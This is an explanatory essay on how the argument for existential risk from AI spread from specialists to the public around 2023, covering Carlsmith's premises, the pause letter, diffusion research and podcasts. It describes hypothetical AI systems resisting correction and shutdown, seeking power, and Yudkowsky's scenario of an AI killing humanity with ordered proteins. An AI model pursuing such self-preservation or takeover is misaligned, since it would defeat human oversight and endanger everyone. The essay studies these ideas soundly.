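# How ideas about AI existential risk spread from specialists to the general public

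## The argument and how it became public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Philosophers, computer scientists and independent writers built the case for worrying about it over roughly two decades, in academic papers, a few books and online forums such as LessWrong. Few people read their work for most of that time. In 2023, the argument reached podcasts, newsletters, front pages and parliaments. One can study how it spread without settling whether the risk is real.

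Two groups matter in that history. Specialists are the researchers and writers who developed the argument before 2023. Intermediaries are the people and outlets, such as podcast hosts, newspapers and ministers' advisers, that receive the argument from someone else and pass it to a new audience.

The term "existential risk" covers more than extinction. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced it, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* as one that, if it went badly, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term could therefore include a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, remarked that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase, because everybody understands it and "existential risk"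 is jargon. But "extinction risk" leaves out every outcome that people survive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

### The specialist version

Specialists never agreed on a single text of the argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most useful one for checking a retelling because it gives a probability for every step. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He set out six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. With his first two premises merged, the argument has five steps.

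1. People may build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. High ability is not enough for the argument. The systems must also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and their plans must reflect an accurate picture of what gaining power over humans would achieve. Carlsmith gave 65% to such systems becoming feasible and, if they do, 80% to strong incentives to build them. His main doubt was that collections of narrow, specialised tools might do the same work.

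2. The goals of these systems may differ from what their designers intended. Current training methods select for behaviour that scores well on some measure, and developers do not directly control the objectives that result. Carlsmith's premise is a comparison: safe systems will be much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive enough to release. He gave it 40%. Testing might expose most of the bad ones, and companies have their own reasons to avoid releasing a product they cannot trust.

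3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist correction. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any objective, an idea that specialists call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gave 65% to released systems seeking power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. He expected smaller failures to come first and to serve as warnings, which people might or might not heed.

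4. Humans might then lose control for good. Carlsmith gave this 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the disempowerment of everyone alive, and recalls, new laws, treaties or outright bans could all intervene.

5. A permanent and unintended loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this 95%, and admitted he had not thought about it very much.

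Multiplying the figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable and asked readers to hold them "very lightly". Low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for being worried about it. Carlsmith, who wrote the most careful statement of the argument, was therefore alarmed by a catastrophe that he thought would probably not happen by 2070, a position that is hard to convey in a headline.

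The argument relies heavily on its third step, which has drawn much of the criticism. As a small piece of evidence for it, Carlsmith cited an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The players earned rewards only for staying hidden or for spotting the hiders, yet they learned strategies that depended on getting control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith called this a toy case, and nobody was trying to train the habit out of the players. He also treated instrumental convergence as an empirical expectation that might not hold. For example, a system running an electrical grid might wrongly send all the power to one town without ever considering a plan for gaining influence.

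*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the leading informal defence of instrumental convergence and the mathematical theorems that are supposed to prove it, and argues that none of them establishes a version strong enough for the existential risk argument. The claim that power is useful for most goals is easy to defend, but the argument also requires that advanced systems with flawed goals will by default seek power on a scale that threatens everyone.

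Carlsmith is skeptical of even the familiar comparison with apes, which says that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that machines could one day control the fate of humans for the same reason. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Older versions of the argument differ from Carlsmith's in ways that matter for judging a retelling. The restatement by Swoboda and colleagues includes an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves its own intelligence, gets better at doing so, and soon leaves humans far behind. Carlsmith put less emphasis on that scenario and did not treat it as essential. A newspaper that describes a machine rewriting itself into a superior mind is therefore repeating an idea from one specialist tradition. Swoboda and colleagues also wrote that Carlsmith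 does not define existential risk, but his 2021 text loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. An event could meet that definition without killing anyone.

Some of the simplification began with specialists themselves. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to simpler claims. "By 2070" becomes "the not-too-distant future", and his comparison of how hard two kinds of system are to build becomes an unqualified statement that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. The review acknowledges the differences, but a journalist who started from the simpler list would have missed several of Carlsmith's conditions.

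### From a book to the front pages

The main public events came in this order:

- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines more intelligent than people might escape human control, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave public warnings of their own.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that, by the account of Fortune (2023), "took the world by storm" and divided experts over what AI would do to the planet.
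- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers.
- May 2023: More than 350 researchers, executives and others, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
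- November 2023: The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, by which time, as Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, observed, the question had already reached the White House and Downing Street.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing specialists, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post that, according to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

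Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out eight years before ChatGPT. The open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit all came within twelve months of ChatGPT's release. World-famous people had been warning that AI could threaten humanity since 2014, so fame alone cannot explain the timing.

### The pause letter

The letter of March 2023 was the first of these events to put a specific demand before the public. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it in consultation with AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the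 labs did not act quickly. The request was narrower than many people thought. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, explained that the pause would apply to a very small number of developers and would not affect other research or products already on the market.

The letter contains very little of the five-step argument. A footnote cites both Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's report in support of the opening claim that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The word "extinction" does not appear. The letter comes closest in four questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outsmart" and replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". Readers therefore met the fourth step as a question, next to more ordinary worries. The letter did not explain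 why a system would seek power or estimate how likely any of this was. It did not misstate Carlsmith, but nobody could have reconstructed his argument from it.

The same footnote drew objections because it also cited people who rejected the letter's priorities. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote one of the cited papers, complained that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and passed over harms already under way. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another cited researcher, had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without approaching human intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing a paper meant only that it supported one particular sentence, a normal academic convention that few newspaper readers would know.

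Most coverage of the letter led with who had signed it. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March and named Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak at the top of the story. Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 31,810. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names to the early lists until the institute tightened its checks.

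For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. (They put the total number of signatures above 50,000, but the Future of Life Institute's own count is lower.) Almost none of their respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic view in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and they worried about misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. At least one, James Koppel, was extremely worried about existential risk and held that even a 1% chance of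 wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build such systems.

Roughly a quarter of the signatories contacted replied, and the students wrote the paper for a university course, so its proportions are a poor guide to the views of the thousands of others who signed. It does show that people could sign the letter without believing all of it, since several respondents said so under their own names. Many of these experts lent their standing to a message they did not fully accept. A reader who took the list of signatories as a count of scientists expecting catastrophe would have been badly wrong, and could not have discovered the mistake from the letter itself.

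### Three explanations

There are three competing explanations for what happened in 2023. The first is that people took the argument seriously because a scientist, host or columnist they already trusted had interpreted it for them. The second is that these messengers added little, because ChatGPT let millions of people see a capable machine for themselves after decades of films and novels about machines that turn on their makers. The third is that the warning spread because donors funded the organisations promoting it and AI companies stood to gain from talk of how powerful their products might become.

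All three could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations on four points. The first is how retelling affects the argument. If interpreters shaped belief, the content should show their influence, whereas an audience reacting to ChatGPT would hardly need an interpreter. The second is where specific claims changed on their way from source to public, and whether specialists, journalists or company executives changed them. The third is public opinion, which offers a more direct test. If intermediaries changed people's beliefs, the shift should appear among those who heard them, but if events did, it should also appear among people who never listened to a podcast on the subject. The fourth is who reached politicians, since well-known scientists, donor-funded organisations and company executives all had ways to reach them and did not all want the same thing.

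## What research on opinion leaders and diffusion predicts

Social scientists have studied diffusion, the spread of an idea or practice through a population over time, since the 1940s. They developed their models to explain elections, riots, and the adoption of farming methods and household appliances. The models are still useful for studying 2023 because they make different predictions about when opinion will change, whose opinion will change first, and how much the messenger matters.

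### The two-step flow

For *The People's Choice* (1944), the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. Conversations with people they knew seemed to influence these voters more than radio and newspapers did. At the end of the book, the researchers proposed the two-step flow, in which "ideas often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders", who pass them on to people who pay less attention. A common view at the time was that the media acted directly on isolated individuals. Katz (2015), who did much to develop the two-step hypothesis, recalled that the discovery that face-to-face influence was "alive and kicking" weakened the idea that the public was an easy target for anyone with access to the media.

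Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tested the idea in Decatur, Illinois, and published the results as *Personal Influence* in 1955. Their interviewers spoke to more than 700 women in June 1945 and again in August. They asked whether each woman had recently tried a new brand of coffee or soap, changed her hair or clothes, seen a film, or changed her mind about a public question such as President Truman's foreign policy. If she reported a change, they asked who had influenced it, then tried to find that person and check her account. An opinion leader could therefore be a relative who influenced her choice of coffee.

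The results were weakest for politics. Gitlin (1978) pointed out in *Media Sociology* that 58% of the changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the woman could remember, a figure Katz and Lazarsfeld had reported but left out of their general conclusion. In follow-up interviews, 71% of the people who had supposedly given advice about shopping confirmed it, compared with only 37% for public affairs. Among people who had supposedly received advice, 57% confirmed it for shopping and 38% for public affairs.

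Gitlin wrote that these data are entirely consistent with direct influence by the media. They are also consistent with substantial personal influence, since 42% of the changes involved a remembered contact and people forget conversations. The results mainly suggest that people are bad at identifying what changed their minds about politics, which is a problem for any survey that asks why they came to worry about AI.

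The study had other faults. It counted influence only where an opinion changed, so a woman whose husband talked her out of changing her mind counted as uninfluenced. It found its experts on public affairs by asking for someone who "keeps up with the news", and such people get most of what they know from the media. Gitlin compared this to studying how streets affect death rates during a flood, when the streets only carry the water. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much of the hypothesis is correct. Katz judged it "largely corroborated and considerably refined" in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), but two decades later Gitlin found that most of the repeat studies had contradicted or severely qualified it.

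The two-step flow implies that public opinion in 2023 should have shifted some time after the news did, first among people who follow the subject and then among those who listen to them. But Lazarsfeld's student Joseph Klapper made an exception for new issues. In a passage that Gitlin quotes, Klapper wrote that people have no existing opinion to defend on such issues and "opinion leaders are not yet ready to lead", so the media influence the audience directly. His example was Fidel Castro. Klapper guessed that fewer than 2% of Americans knew Castro's name a few months before he took power, and a year later most Americans held much the same opinion of him. If AI risk was new to most people in early 2023, Klapper's exception would apply to it.

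The term "opinion leader" has also widened since the Decatur study. Many writers now use it for podcast hosts, columnists and well-known scientists who interpret a subject for audiences that trust them and do not follow it closely themselves. Their influence runs mostly one way, because a listener cannot argue with a podcast host as a woman in Decatur could argue with her sister-in-law. Evidence about influence between neighbours may therefore not apply to these public figures.

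### Rogers on who adopts and what spreads

Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, drew on studies of farmers, doctors and many others. He sorted people by how early they adopt something: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority and the late majority (34% each), and laggards (the last 16%). Rogers got these percentages by cutting a bell curve at its standard deviations, so they are not useful for prediction by themselves, but his description of the groups is more useful. Innovators are often too unusual for their neighbours to copy. Early adopters are more respected locally, and Rogers found more opinion leaders among them than in any other group. On this account, specialists on LessWrong could have written about AI risk for years without persuading many people, and a majority would not have considered the argument until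 it had supporters who were more conventional. Rogers also thought that mass media do most to make people aware of an innovation, and that personal contacts do most to persuade them to adopt it.

He listed five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads:

- **Relative advantage:** it improves on what people already have.
- **Compatibility:** it fits their existing values and beliefs.
- **Complexity:** the harder it is to understand, the slower it spreads.
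- **Trialability:** people can try it on a small scale first.
- **Observability:** other people can see the results.

The argument for existential risk does badly on most of Rogers's attributes. Accepting it brings an ordinary person no obvious benefit, Carlsmith's version is complex, with six premises and a probability for each, and nobody can try out or observe an extinction. It does better on compatibility because films and novels had already made rebellious machines familiar. ChatGPT let people test only the step about capable systems. Anyone could watch it write a passable essay, but that gave no evidence about whether a future machine would seek power. Rogers's attributes therefore predict that short versions of the argument would spread much further than the full one, and that ChatGPT users would accept the claim about ability more readily than the claim about power-seeking.

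### Agenda setting

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue received in the news that reached the town. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.9. In their 1972 paper, McCombs and Shaw called this agenda setting, meaning that coverage affects which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they believe about them. Researchers call an issue's rank among a person's concerns its salience.

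A study of one town and a handful of issues cannot show whether news coverage shaped readers' concerns or editors covered what already worried their readers. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later strengthened the causal claim by altering the television news that volunteers watched for a week. The volunteers then gave more importance to the problems the researchers had added.

If the 2023 coverage only set the agenda, more people should have called AI an important issue, while about the same number agreed that it could end humanity. The number calling it important should also have dropped when coverage declined. If people who interpreted the issue for their followers changed those followers' beliefs, agreement that AI could end humanity should have risen among the followers and stayed up after the coverage faded. Polls that measure only how worried people are about AI can't separate these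 two effects.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass put outside influence and imitation into a single equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and tested it on the sales of eleven consumer durables:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which new ones adopt. The left side is therefore the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so at time t. On the right, p is the constant influence from outside, such as the media or events. The coefficient q is influence from other people, and the term qF(t) grows as more of them adopt.

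Multiplying both sides by 1 − F(t) gives the adoption rate: f(t) = (p + qF(t))(1 − F(t)). At the start nobody has adopted, so the rate equals p. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) explain in *The Bass Model* that if q is larger than p, the rate rises to a peak and then falls as fewer people are left to adopt. If q is smaller than p, the rate falls from the first day, as it does for ticket sales of blockbuster films. Any peak comes at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

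With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, where imitation dominates, the peak comes at ln(40)/0.41, or about period 9. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, where outside influence dominates, there is no peak after the start. The share of eventual adopters grows as follows:

| Period | Imitation dominates (p = 0.01, q = 0.4) | Outside influence dominates (p = 0.2, q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 6% | 49% |
| 6 | 21% | 77% |
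| 9 | 49% | 90% |
| 12 | 77% | 96% |

Suppose that each period is one month, starting with the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If imitation dominated, a monthly poll would look almost flat through the winter, climb fastest around the end of August 2023 and level off in 2024. If outside influence dominated, the poll would jump at once and then flatten. By the end of March 2023, just after the pause letter, 9% of the people who would ever accept the claim would have done so under imitation, compared with 61% under outside influence. If only a fifth of the public would ever accept it, a poll of the whole public would show about 2% and 12%.

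The choice of a month is arbitrary, and marketers usually count in years. The textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and of q between 0.38 and 0.53, so most products spread mainly by imitation. These averages may be biased because, as Lilien and colleagues note, researchers know little about the sales patterns of innovations that failed. Similarly, nobody has collected the growth curves of all the alarming arguments that never spread beyond their original forums.

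A polling curve is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. A podcast host who persuades a million listeners adds to p, the equation's term for outside influence, just as a news event does. An early jump could therefore come from trusted interpreters or from the public reacting to ChatGPT without them. A slow S-shaped curve does not prove imitation either, because a gradual increase in coverage can also produce one.

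The effect of donors' spending is also hard to detect. Lilien and colleagues describe an extension of the model that multiplies the rate of adoption by a factor for marketing effort, which depends on the percentage change in advertising. If donors increased their spending by the same percentage every month, the factor would be constant, so p and q would look larger but the curve would keep its usual shape. Only a sudden burst of spending would visibly change that shape.

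### Thresholds and repeated exposure

The Bass model treats everyone as equally easy to persuade. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, began with the differences between people. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will join in. He imagined 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else has a threshold of at least 2.

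The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. Granovetter argues that nobody can safely infer what a crowd's members wanted from what the crowd did. Knowing their average threshold does not help much in predicting the size of a riot. If the thresholds of 100 people form a bell curve around 25 with a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops at about four people under his rule, but with a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone joins.

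Threshold models explain public acts better than private beliefs. A professor who would have looked eccentric as the first person to warn about extinction risked much less as the three-hundredth to sign a statement. The burst of expert warnings in spring 2023 could therefore have happened without many experts changing their minds, because each warning made the next one easier. For the same reason, the relative silence of earlier years does not show that experts were unconcerned.

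Granovetter also mentioned people who need to hear a rumour from more than one person before they believe it enough to pass it on. Damon Centola and Michael Macy developed this idea in 2007 under the name complex contagion. A simple contagion, such as measles or news of a job vacancy, needs only one contact to spread, while a complex contagion needs several, often because the behaviour is risky or the claim is hard to believe. In an experiment published in 2010, Centola placed more than 1,500 volunteers in online health networks and watched who signed up for a forum after their contacts did. About 54% joined in networks where people's contacts overlapped, so that they received repeated signals, compared with about 38% in networks with random links.

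Signing up for a health forum is a much smaller commitment than accepting that machines might end humanity, so the percentages do not apply here. But the distinction between the two kinds of contagion seems relevant to 2023. People could learn from one headline that a famous scientist had left Google to warn about AI, but they may have needed to hear the warning from a podcast, a newspaper and a worried friend before they believed it. If so, a single viral moment should raise awareness much more than belief, and people who met the argument through several unconnected sources should have changed their views most.

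### Do influential people matter?

*Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) used computer simulations to test whether opinion leaders matter as much as decades of marketing research had supposed. Watts and Dodds simulated populations of up to 10,000 people, gave each person a threshold for changing and a random set of others to influence, and called the 10% who could influence the most people "influentials". They then activated one person and measured how far the change spread.

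Large cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people, who would change their minds after seeing a single contact do so. Almost anyone could start a large cascade if the network contained enough of these people and they were connected, but otherwise nobody could. Influentials had an advantage, though it was usually smaller than their number of contacts would suggest. In populations where the average person influenced three others, an influential directly reached about twice as many people but set off cascades barely larger than average. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind, temperature and dry fuel and hardly at all on the spark.

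They varied the model to test whether the result held. When they made influence much more unequal, so that the best-connected person influenced 119 others instead of 12, influentials mattered more. In networks only just connected enough for large cascades, influentials set off cascades more than ten times the average size. But cascades in these unequal populations were smaller overall, because easily influenced people had fewer contacts to pass the change on to. In another version, people could catch an idea from a single contact, as they would a disease. Influentials' advantage in cascade size was then always smaller than their advantage in the number of people they reached.

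If AI risk spread in this way, the public's readiness mattered more than who delivered the message, and someone else would have had the same effect if Hinton had kept quiet. But Watts and Dodds excluded public figures from their study. They wrote that Oprah Winfrey's influence is a question about the media, and they classed popular bloggers with newspaper columnists. They also knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others, far fewer than a successful podcast reaches. Their simulations therefore cannot show that podcast hosts or famous scientists made no difference in 2023. The simulations apply to what happened afterwards, when listeners talked to their friends, and even there the networks are invented because nobody had measured real ones in enough detail.

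Their warning about hindsight applies more widely. After any striking change, it is easy to find the people who seem to have started it and conclude that they must have been special. A history that begins with Hinton's resignation and works forward to the Bletchley Park summit could be wrong in this way even if every statement in it is true.

### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this shortcut can produce an "availability cascade" across a whole society. A claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and the more plausible it seems, the more they repeat it, whether or not it is true.

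Two processes usually combine to drive an availability cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein imagined a man who seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. A second man has doubts but believes it because the first does, and two more follow them. By the time a fifth man hears about the dump, all his friends agree, and he assumes that they cannot all be wrong. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the claim to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think.

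The pause letter shows how an informational cascade could start without any social pressure. Some signatories did not share its apocalyptic view, so a reader who took every name as a separate judgement about catastrophe would have been in Entin's position. Repetition can have a similar effect. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which hearing a statement again made it seem more valid, so one scientist quoted in ten newspapers may have much the same effect as several scientists who agree. This makes it harder to count the independent sources that complex contagion requires.

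Beliefs that spread by cascade are fragile because they rest on little information. If public concern about AI risk spread this way in 2023, it should have fallen sharply after some modest piece of reassuring news, and concern that lasted for years would count against a pure cascade. Cascades can also be local and spread through one group without reaching the next, so polls might show intense worry among people who work in technology, for example, and very little elsewhere.

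Third, listeners discount claims from people with a stake in the matter. A chemical industry spokesman who says that a dump is safe may even increase suspicion. Reactions to an AI executive who says that his own product could be catastrophic are harder to predict. Some listeners will believe him because he seems to be speaking against his interests, and others will hear an advertisement for a very powerful product. The explanation based on company interests therefore depends partly on what the audience thought the companies were trying to do.

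Kuran and Sunstein's "availability entrepreneurs" are people who try to start a cascade to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic. A donor-funded organisation that publicises AI risk could fit the description and still be sincere and correct. Calling something an availability cascade does not refute it, since Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism as well as panics over minor hazards. They also consider it rational for people with little information to be guided by others.

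### What counts as adopting a belief

The basic Bass model can't represent how people hold beliefs, because it allows only a single, permanent switch from not adopting to adopting. Beliefs come in degrees, people can drop them without telling anyone, and people may give different answers to two versions of the same question. There is also no date of adoption to record, as there is when someone buys a refrigerator.

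"Adopting" the idea of existential risk from AI could mean having heard of it, thinking it possible, thinking it likely, ranking it among the most important issues, or doing something about it. A person can meet some of these definitions and not others. Carlsmith adopted the idea if adoption means taking the risk seriously, but a survey that defined it as expecting the catastrophe to happen would count him as a sceptic.

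The models also suit different meanings of adoption. The Bass equation best suits awareness, which people seldom lose. Agenda setting concerns salience. Threshold models apply to visible acts such as signing a statement, and complex contagion applies to beliefs that people accept only reluctantly. Awareness could therefore rise quickly while belief rises slowly in the same population, so a comparison of the three explanations has to use one definition throughout. In the table below, adoption means agreeing that the risk is real and serious.

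| Explanation | Timing | Who changes first | Effect of a trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediaries | Agreement rises after interpreters take up the argument, with a delay after the events themselves | Regular followers of those interpreters, then the people they talk to | Large: the same claim persuades more people when it comes from someone they trust |
| Events and a prepared audience | Agreement jumps after ChatGPT or another major event, then levels off | People who used ChatGPT or saw the news, whichever hosts they follow | Small among people with the same exposure to the events |
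| Money and company interests | Agreement follows bursts of campaign spending or company publicity, even in months without major events | Audiences that funded organisations and companies set out to reach | Depends on motives: learning who paid, or who stands to gain, should weaken it |

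## The view that trusted intermediaries carried the argument

A newcomer who read the case for existential risk on LessWrong or in Bostrom's book had little reason to trust the writer over the many other people who predict the end of the world. On the trusted-intermediaries view, someone the newcomer already trusted had to vouch for the argument. In 2023, newsletter writers, podcast hosts, famous scientists and reporters took it to people who would not have accepted it from a forum post.

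If this view is right, each group got the argument from the one before it, and audiences believed it because of who was speaking. The first claim is easier to check, because borrowing leaves traces in dates, interviews and repeated phrases. This evidence is good for some steps and missing for others.

### Newsletters

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who once wrote for LessWrong, started the newsletter Astral Codex Ten in January 2021. Readers who came for his essays on medicine, books and politics also found essays on AI risk. In March 2023 he explained why he was less pessimistic than some specialists, though he still put the chance of catastrophe at about a third. The newsletter had about 125,000 subscribers in 2026, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Meet the Meetups Czar*. Around the start of 2023, it was losing roughly 10% of its paying subscribers a year. Paying subscribers are a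 poor guide to total readership, but there was no rush of new ones just before the argument reached the general public.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card player, began a weekly round-up of AI news in February 2023. He wrote for people who wanted to follow the subject closely and also posted the round-ups on LessWrong, so many of his readers already knew the argument.

Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, had a more professional audience. Clark was a technology reporter and then OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic. According to his current biography, the newsletter has 70,000 readers a week. He describes its purpose as reducing "information asymmetries" between people who build AI and everyone else. Readers did pass his words on. On *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, a page of his blog, the software developer Willison quotes a warning by Clark, dated 22 March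 2023, that nobody yet knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do or how people might misuse it. That warning, however, was much milder than a claim that AI could cause human extinction.

The link from forums to newsletters is well established because some of the same people wrote for both. It is much harder to show that the podcasts got the argument from the newsletters.

### The podcasts of early 2023

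Over seven weeks in early 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the argument at length on three podcasts. Bankless, a podcast for cryptocurrency investors, released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) on 20 February. Lex Fridman, whose long interviews with scientists and executives had a much larger following, released his interview on 30 March. Dwarkesh Patel, a young interviewer popular with people in technology, followed on 6 April with a four-hour episode in which he suggested one reason after another why AI might not kill everyone.

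Ezra Klein reached a different audience, the politically engaged readers of the New York Times. In a column on 12 March, he cited a survey of AI experts whose median answer was a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI, causing extinction or something similarly bad. He found the figure hard to fathom, although he had spoken to many people who put it higher. Nine days later he interviewed Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had written about AI risk for years.

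None of these hosts seems to have needed a newsletter to find the argument. Ryan Sean Adams, who presents Bankless with David Hoffman, told Yudkowsky that he had read a lot of his writing and had heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. Klein had been talking directly to people in the field. Fridman already knew the argument well enough to put it to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, five days before the Yudkowsky episode. The hosts were drawing separately on the same small group of specialists, so the argument appears to have spread from that group to each host rather than along a chain.

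On Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, Yudkowsky recommended Piper as someone good at explaining the subject, and a month later she appeared on Klein's show. Klein probably didn't find her through the podcast, since he had co-founded Vox, where she worked.

In the podcasts the specialist also did most of the explaining himself. A commenter on a specialist forum welcomed the Patel interview as part of a "media blitz tour", and Yudkowsky told Bankless that he had time for podcasts because he was on a sabbatical. The hosts added an audience and a recommendation. A later case, the campaign group ControlAI, shows the value of reaching someone else's audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the group's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, compared with 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had helped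 transcribe the Bankless episode for LessWrong in 2023, so at least some of that episode's audience was already worried.

### Inside the Bankless episode

Adams and Hoffman had planned to end an episode on AI with its effects on cryptocurrency, but they dropped that part because by then it seemed pointless. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams said that he was shaken, that he did not know enough to disagree fully with anything his guest had said, and that nobody should listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis.

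Adams opened the interview with ChatGPT, which by then had more than 100 million users, and asked whether people should worry about it. Yudkowsky put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero. Adams then asked what a superintelligence would look like, why it would want to kill people, why it could not be more like a gentle parent, and why people could not build good AIs to fight the bad ones. He introduced some of these as questions from his ten-year-old self. Asking newcomers' questions, which specialists stopped asking long ago, is probably the most useful thing an interviewer from outside the field can do.

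Yudkowsky fitted his answers to the audience. He said that an ordinary investor cannot reliably outguess the market price of Microsoft shares, and that a superintelligence would have that kind of advantage over all of humanity on every subject. To explain why a machine might not pursue the goals its makers intended, he pointed out that evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans use condoms. He said the machine would have a use for the atoms in people's bodies, even though it would not hate anyone. When Hoffman suggested that AI might enslave humanity, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that everyone would be dead.

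He also described how it might happen. An AI would email instructions to laboratories that make proteins to order, pay somebody to mix the proteins, and use them to build microscopic machines that spread through the air. A few days later, everyone on Earth would fall over dead in the same second. Neither host could judge whether this was feasible.

Unlike the pause letter, the episode gave listeners most of Carlsmith's argument, but Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than Carlsmith. Carlsmith originally estimated the risk at about 5%, whereas Yudkowsky gave no figure and said that a good outcome would require him to be wrong about something. He acknowledged that his view was not the consensus and named people who disagreed, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. He added that few opposing views would survive a few minutes of questioning by someone who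 knew what to ask. An outsider would have come away with a fairly full account of the argument, but with a level of confidence found at one extreme of specialist opinion.

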